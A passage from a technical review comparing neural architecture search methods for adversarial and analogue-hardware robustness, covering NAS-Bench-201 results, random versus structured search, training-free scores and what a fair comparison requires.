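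*GenoArmory* (2025), which tested models of DNA sequences, found that attacks succeeded less often when the models' weights and activations were rounded to 8 bits. The effect was large for DNABERT-2 and minimal for NT1. A method that removes outliers to make models easier to quantise left them more vulnerable to attack than ordinary quantisation did. This is only one result in an unusual field, but it suggests that designers who remove outliers from a transformer should retest its adversarial robustness.

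### Whether the same architectures do well on both

All of these experiments change the hardware or the training and keep the architecture mostly the same. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared architectures directly in *Robust ART*. They trained 49 well-known designs on ImageNet with settings as similar as possible, then tested them on adversarial attacks, natural corruptions and what they called system noise.

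No design was in the top five for both adversarial attacks and system noise. The top five under AutoAttack were all transformers, with ViTAE-S first, while the top five under system noise were all convolutional networks, with EfficientNet-B4 first and DenseNet-201 second. Several convolutional networks, such as ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152, handled both system noise and natural corruptions well.

"System noise" here means small differences in how software decodes and resizes an image before it reaches the network. Tang and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied across these decoding and resizing options. Because this noise doesn't include errors in a chip's arithmetic, the result doesn't show that robustness to hardware noise conflicts with adversarial robustness. DenseNet-201 ranked second on this test, but its smaller relative DenseNet-121 lost the most accuracy after a year on the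 analogue chip that Rasch and colleagues simulated.

The adversarial ranking also needs cautious interpretation, because these networks had no defence. In the worst case over several attacks, the transformer ViT-B/16 kept 22.3 per cent accuracy at the smallest perturbation budgets, 0.06 per cent at the middle ones and none at the largest. The ranking also depended on the budget. Under PGD, the transformer DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

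Adversarial training made convolutional networks more sensitive to decoding and resizing, but made transformers slightly less sensitive. With one version of adversarial training, the standard deviation of ViT-B/16's accuracy across the processing options fell from 0.65 to 0.39. Tao and colleagues' results all come from convolutional networks, so they don't show whether transformers also keep their tolerance of chip errors after adversarial training.

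NAS-Bench-201 offers a better comparison because researchers have tested the same cells for both kinds of robustness. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that the ten most robust cells after adversarial training had 3×3 convolutions on most of their six edges and usually a skip connection on one. Bessalah and colleagues found that the cells that tolerated analogue noise also had many 3×3 convolutions, which made up 32 per cent of their operations, and few 1×1 convolutions.

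One group contains the ten best cells and the other a quarter of all the accurate ones, so they are not equally selective. A closer comparison uses the single cell that was most accurate after a day on the simulated chip. Its network has 802,000 parameters, which is consistent with a cell that has three 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. Many of the cells most robust to attacks have five 3×3 convolutions, which would give about 1.3 million parameters. Extra convolutions may therefore help less against analogue noise than against attacks.

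Using 3×3 convolutions gives a network more capacity to learn, which adversarial training requires, so the shared preference for them doesn't prove that they are especially resistant to disturbance.

Published figures are enough for a rough estimate of how well the two rankings agree. Let a be the Spearman correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, which is 0.970. Let b be the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the simulated chip. For hardware-aware training, Bessalah and colleagues give a Kendall coefficient of 0.66, which corresponds to a Spearman coefficient of about 0.85 if the data are roughly bell-shaped. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness must then lie between

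ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

or about 0.70 and 0.95. So when each network gets the training that suits the disturbance, cells that do well on one should mostly do well on the other. Without hardware-aware training, the range is about 0.25 to 0.68. For networks with neither defence, the same calculation allows almost any value, because ordinary accuracy says little about how an undefended network fares under PGD.

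Most of this agreement could come from the ability to learn, which helps with both kinds of robustness. Comparing cells with about the same ordinary accuracy would show whether anything else connects them. Both groups give results for every cell, so the comparison needs no new training. A good pair to start with is the two cells that have identical operations but scored 86 and 44 per cent on the noisy chip.

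## Whether search beats random choice and simple scaling

An architecture search that tries 150 networks will usually find a better one than a designer who tries only one. To justify the effort, the search should also beat the best of 150 networks picked at random, as well as a larger network or longer training that uses the same computation. NAS-Bench-201 is a good place to start because researchers have tested every network in it and already know which is best.

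### Searches with a known best answer

Wu, Liu and colleagues tried several search methods on their adversarially trained networks. Random search draws networks independently and keeps the best, while local search repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring network. Regularised evolution changes good networks slightly and discards the oldest. Each of these three methods could look up the accuracy of 150 networks, and the results are averages over 100 searches. The table also includes two methods that train no candidates, KNAS and NASI, and two gradient-based methods. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255.

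| Method | What guides the search | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network in the set | – | 79.4 | 48.2 |
| Local search | Accuracy under PGD | 79.4 | 48.1 |
| Local search | Accuracy on unaltered images | 79.6 | 47.8 |
| Regularised evolution | Accuracy under PGD | 78.9 | 47.8 |
| Random search | Accuracy under PGD | 77.1 | 47.1 |
| Random search | Accuracy on unaltered images | 77.9 | 47.0 |
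| KNAS | A score that needs no training | 76.7 | 47.2 |
| NASI | A score that needs no training | 66.6 | 37.9 |
| AdvRush | Gradients, with a curvature penalty | 58.7 | 33.0 |
| DARTS | Gradients, for accuracy alone | 33.2 | 21.3 |

Optimizing for robustness added 0.3 points to local search and 0.1 to random search. When both were optimized for accuracy under PGD, local search scored 1.0 point higher than random search. Local search came within 0.1 points of the best network, so a better search method could add at most 0.1 points here.

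Random search does well because good networks are common. The best of k random draws ranks, on average, about 1/(k + 1) of the way down the set, so the best of 150 should rank about 43rd out of 6,466. A network around that rank is apparently only about a point worse than the best one.

An even simpler choice would be the largest cell, which has 3×3 convolutions on all six edges. It differs from the usual pattern among the ten most robust cells on only one edge, where the pattern has a skip connection. The benchmark contains this cell's score, but the comparison of search methods doesn't include it.

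Bessalah and colleagues compared searches for the network that was most accurate after one day on their simulated analogue chip. All the networks in the next table had hardware-aware training.

| Method | Accuracy after a day (per cent) | Variation over a month (points) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network in the set | 90.53 | 0.79 | 802,000 |
| AnalogNAS | 90.04 | 2.13 | 567,000 |
| Random search | 89.93 | 3.71 | 802,000 |
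| Evolutionary algorithm | 89.34 | 0.59 | 834,000 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 82.65 | 6.43 | 766,000 |

AnalogNAS beat random search by 0.11 points, which is less than the uncertainty of about 0.3 points on each result, but its network had 29 per cent fewer parameters and drifted less. The general evolutionary algorithm found a more stable network than any of the methods designed for analogue hardware, although Bessalah and colleagues conclude that those methods find more stable networks. The searches mainly maximised accuracy after a day, so some of the differences in stability may be due to chance.

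This random search used a predictor trained on 900 networks with known accuracy. Its search time of 201 seconds doesn't include training those networks. A designer who had already trained 900 random networks could keep the best one, which would rank about seventh out of 6,466 on average, so the predictor and the search may add nothing in a set this small.

Choosing from many networks still helped a great deal. The median network scored 85.49 per cent after hardware-aware training, before any drift. Random search with the predictor found one that scored 89.93 per cent, more than four points higher, even after a day of drift. But Bayesian optimisation, a more sophisticated method that uses a statistical model to choose each new trial, found a network only about as good as a typical one.

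*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey of search methods, reports a similar pattern more widely, with random search often matching or beating structured methods on a fixed budget. The survey explains that performance usually depends on only a few settings. This is why random search beats grid search, which keeps retrying the same few values of the settings that matter. The explanation is less relevant to local search, which had a small but real advantage in the adversarial benchmark.

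### Scores that need no training

KNAS scores a network while its weights are still random, using a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. For two images x and x′, this is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. A large value means that a weight update for one image also changes the output for the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the smallest eigenvalue λ of the table of these values limits the training error after time t:

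error(t) ≤ e^(−λt) · error(0)

A larger λ therefore guarantees faster learning. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that the kernel predicted robust accuracy better when they computed it from attacked images. Using these images, KNAS found a network as robust as the one random search found, without the 150 adversarial training runs that random search would need outside a benchmark. NASI also avoids training, but the network it found was about nine points worse, so the choice of score matters.

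Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, combined the kernel with AdvRush's estimate of curvature:

score = −e^(tK) · C

Here K is the average kernel value over layers and pairs of images, and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs, both computed with random weights. The minus sign means a high K lowers the score. Feng, Ou and colleagues found that a higher K was associated with higher ordinary accuracy but lower adversarial accuracy, and attributed this to a trade-off between the two.

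That trade-off does not appear in NAS-RobBench-201, where the networks that classify unaltered images best are also the most robust. This may be why the score did no better than random search there. *TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the score against one of its own. The earlier score led to a network with 47.0 per cent accuracy under PGD. The paper's own search found the best network in the benchmark, at 48.1 per cent by the paper's measurement, and needed as few as 130 evaluations.

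However, Yang, Zhu and colleagues note that selecting networks by their score tends to favour convolutions over pooling, which adds parameters, so the score may partly measure network size. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, compared training-free scores for ordinary accuracy and found that none reliably beat counting a network's parameters or operations. They had to add some training, using about 1 per cent of the computation needed for full training, to rank networks well in all four of their image search spaces. A training-free score for robustness should also have to beat a parameter count.

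### Larger search spaces

Supporters of search reply that NAS-Bench-201 is too small to show what search can do. TRNAS searches a space of about 10²⁰ networks, too many to test, and the best ones could be much better than anything in the benchmark.

But a larger search space doesn't by itself make random search worse. The best of 150 random draws ranks in the top 0.7 per cent on average, whatever the size of the space. A more careful search has an advantage only if a few networks in that top group are much better than the rest. There is some reason to expect this. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou and colleagues, 2024) concluded that accurate and robust networks tend to have different structures near the input and the output. NAS-Bench-201 can't represent such a network because it repeats the same cell throughout.

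Results from the larger DARTS space modestly support the reply. Feng, Ou and colleagues scored 1,000 random networks from this space and adversarially trained the one with the highest score. It reached 49.97 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.52 for PDARTS, which was found by searching for ordinary accuracy alone. That 1.5-point gain is larger than the 0.3 points gained by aiming local search at robustness in the small benchmark. But two other searches aimed at robustness, RACL and RobNet-free, beat PDARTS by less than 0.1 points in the same comparison.

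Progress in this space has mostly reduced the computation needed for search. AdvRush, which Feng, Ou and colleagues left out of their main comparison, had already reached 50.05 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack in 2021. Yang, Zhu and colleagues repeated their search 20 times and averaged 52.96 per cent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.38. AdvRush had scored 53.07 per cent under the same attack.

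A method that works in one search space can also fail in another. AdvRush did very well in the DARTS space, but in NAS-RobBench-201 its network was 14 points less robust than the one random search found. DARTS did even worse there, and its network classified only a third of unaltered images correctly. DARTS is known for filling cells with skip connections, which have no weights to train, and this would explain the low accuracy.

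Searching can be harder when more of the design is allowed to change. NERO-Net could change almost every layer, but its final network was less robust under AutoAttack than the one it started from. Valentim and colleagues found that small design changes affected adversarial accuracy more unpredictably than ordinary accuracy. When that happens, designs similar to a good network are less likely to be good, and a search that relies on small improvements loses much of its advantage over random choice.

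Whether search beats random choice is largely untested on analogue hardware. AnalogNAS found a network that beat ResNet32 on a real chip, but a good network picked at random from the same large search space and given the same hardware-aware training might also have beaten ResNet32.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test needs several training runs, because the gains are about as large as the differences between runs. Valentim and colleagues trained each of their two networks ten times, and the standard deviations under AutoAttack were 0.66 and 0.86 points. If they had trained each network only once, the difference between the two scores would have had a standard deviation of

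√(0.66² + 0.86²) ≈ 1.1 points

A lead of 1.5 points between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Training each network five times would cut the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.5 points. The search needs repeating as well, since it may find a different network each time.

All the networks also need the same training recipe. Under 20 steps of PGD, RACL's network scored 49.34 per cent in its own paper, 50.62 in the AdvRush paper and 52.18 in the comparison by Feng, Ou and colleagues. This spread of almost three points exceeds most of the gains that search papers report. Copying scores from earlier papers is therefore risky, and the figures that Feng, Ou and colleagues give for ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, DARTS, PDARTS and RobNet-free are identical to those in the AdvRush paper. A shared recipe can still favour some networks, because wide networks need a heavier penalty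 for changing their output under attack. Each network should therefore get the same amount of tuning.

Networks with equal parameter counts can need different amounts of computation. The network that Feng, Ou and colleagues found has only 3.4 million parameters, against 11.2 million for ResNet-18, but it performs 556 million operations per image, against 38 million for ResNet-18 and 60 million for DenseNet-121. The low counts for the two hand-designed networks match the versions made for large ImageNet photographs, which shrink the image in their first layers and so lose much of the detail in a 32-by-32-pixel picture. The version of ResNet-18 that researchers usually run on CIFAR-10 needs about 15 times as much computation as the ImageNet version, roughly the same as the searched network. If the robustness scores also came from the ImageNet versions, part of the searched network's lead is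 due to a weak baseline.

The test should use AutoAttack and compare the network the search found with random networks from the same space, given the same adversarial or hardware-aware training, and with a standard network scaled to the same size and computation. Gambella and colleagues argue that scaling is wasteful because WideResNet-28-10 has 3.27 times as many parameters as ResNet-18 for about 5 per cent more robust accuracy, but simply widening a network is a poor way to scale it. Huang, Wang and colleagues designed a WideResNet by hand with a narrower last stage. It scored 54.1 per cent under PGD with 4.3 million parameters, while AdvRush scored 53.07 per cent with 4.2 million. The training recipes differed, so this doesn't prove that the hand-designed network is better, but a search paper should include a baseline like it.

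None of the gains in this section meets all these conditions. The local search on NAS-RobBench-201 comes closest, with identical training, 100 repetitions and random search as a baseline. But Wu, Liu and colleagues compared the searches under FGSM and PGD rather than AutoAttack, which they had also run on every network, and they didn't include a scaled standard network. NERO-Net used identical training, AutoAttack and ten training runs, but its network was eight times as large as the one that outperformed it. Feng, Ou and colleagues used AutoAttack, but their main comparison includes neither random networks nor a widened network. The analogue benchmark averages each accuracy over 25 runs with fresh hardware noise, which does not replace retraining the networks.

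### Spending the same computation on training

Wu, Liu and colleagues needed about 1.84 GPU-hours to train and test each network once. Without the benchmark, a search that tries 150 networks would take about 276 GPU-hours. In that time, local search would find a network 0.9 points more robust than the one KNAS finds without training any candidates.

Training on more data can help much more than that. Huang, Wang and colleagues added ten times as many images as CIFAR-10 provides for training, which helped raise the standard WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly 12 points. The comparison is inexact because the WideResNet takes far more compute to train than a NAS-Bench-201 network, which probably couldn't make full use of so many images. Still, a gain that large suggests that someone with a fixed budget should improve the data and training first.

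For analogue hardware, it also makes sense to use hardware-aware training before searching for a better network. This training raised the median accuracy in AnalogNAS-Bench by 25 points, and each network needed only its own retraining. Choosing a good network then added four to five points, but this relied on a predictor that needed the results of 900 networks.

Training-free search uses so little compute that it avoids most of this trade-off. The search by Feng, Ou and colleagues took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 24 minutes, far less than adversarially training the network it chose. Even a half-point gain is worth that much compute, provided that the network with the best score is better than a random pick or the largest network that fits.

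A designer runs a search once, whereas a larger network uses more energy every time it runs and may not fit on the chip. Comparisons of training budgets leave out this advantage of search. For a small device, AnalogNAS's 29 per cent reduction in parameters could matter more than its 0.11-point lead in accuracy.

### Searches that language models design

Most searches choose from options that people wrote in advance. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) used language models to generate the options instead. In their system, AgentNAS, a language model proposes networks and learns from the results. The system then divides the best design into parts, with up to eight alternatives for each, and a conventional search looks for the best combination.

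AgentNAS beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, which included classifying images, tagging sounds and predicting fluid flow. The language model's own design already beat the best published baseline on ten tasks. On CIFAR-100, that design misclassified 16.74 per cent of images, and the conventional search reduced this to 15.50 per cent. Jeong, Kim and Kim also cite several studies which found that the range of networks a search space can express matters at least as much as the search algorithm.

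These tests measured errors on ordinary data, without attacks or hardware noise. No 2026 search that covers transformers or uses language-model agents appears to have reported accuracy under AutoAttack or on a noisy chip. Neither of the two exhaustive benchmarks contains transformers, so they can't provide the missing results.

AgentNAS could search for robustness if its score included accuracy under attack, but adversarially training the candidates would take much more computing time. AgentNAS evaluates up to 320 networks and limits each to an hour on one GPU. Yang, Zhu and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes more than ten times as much computing time as ordinary training, so the same search could take over 3,000 GPU-hours. Training-free scores could shorten the search by rejecting weak candidates early, if they work for transformers as well as for small convolutional networks.
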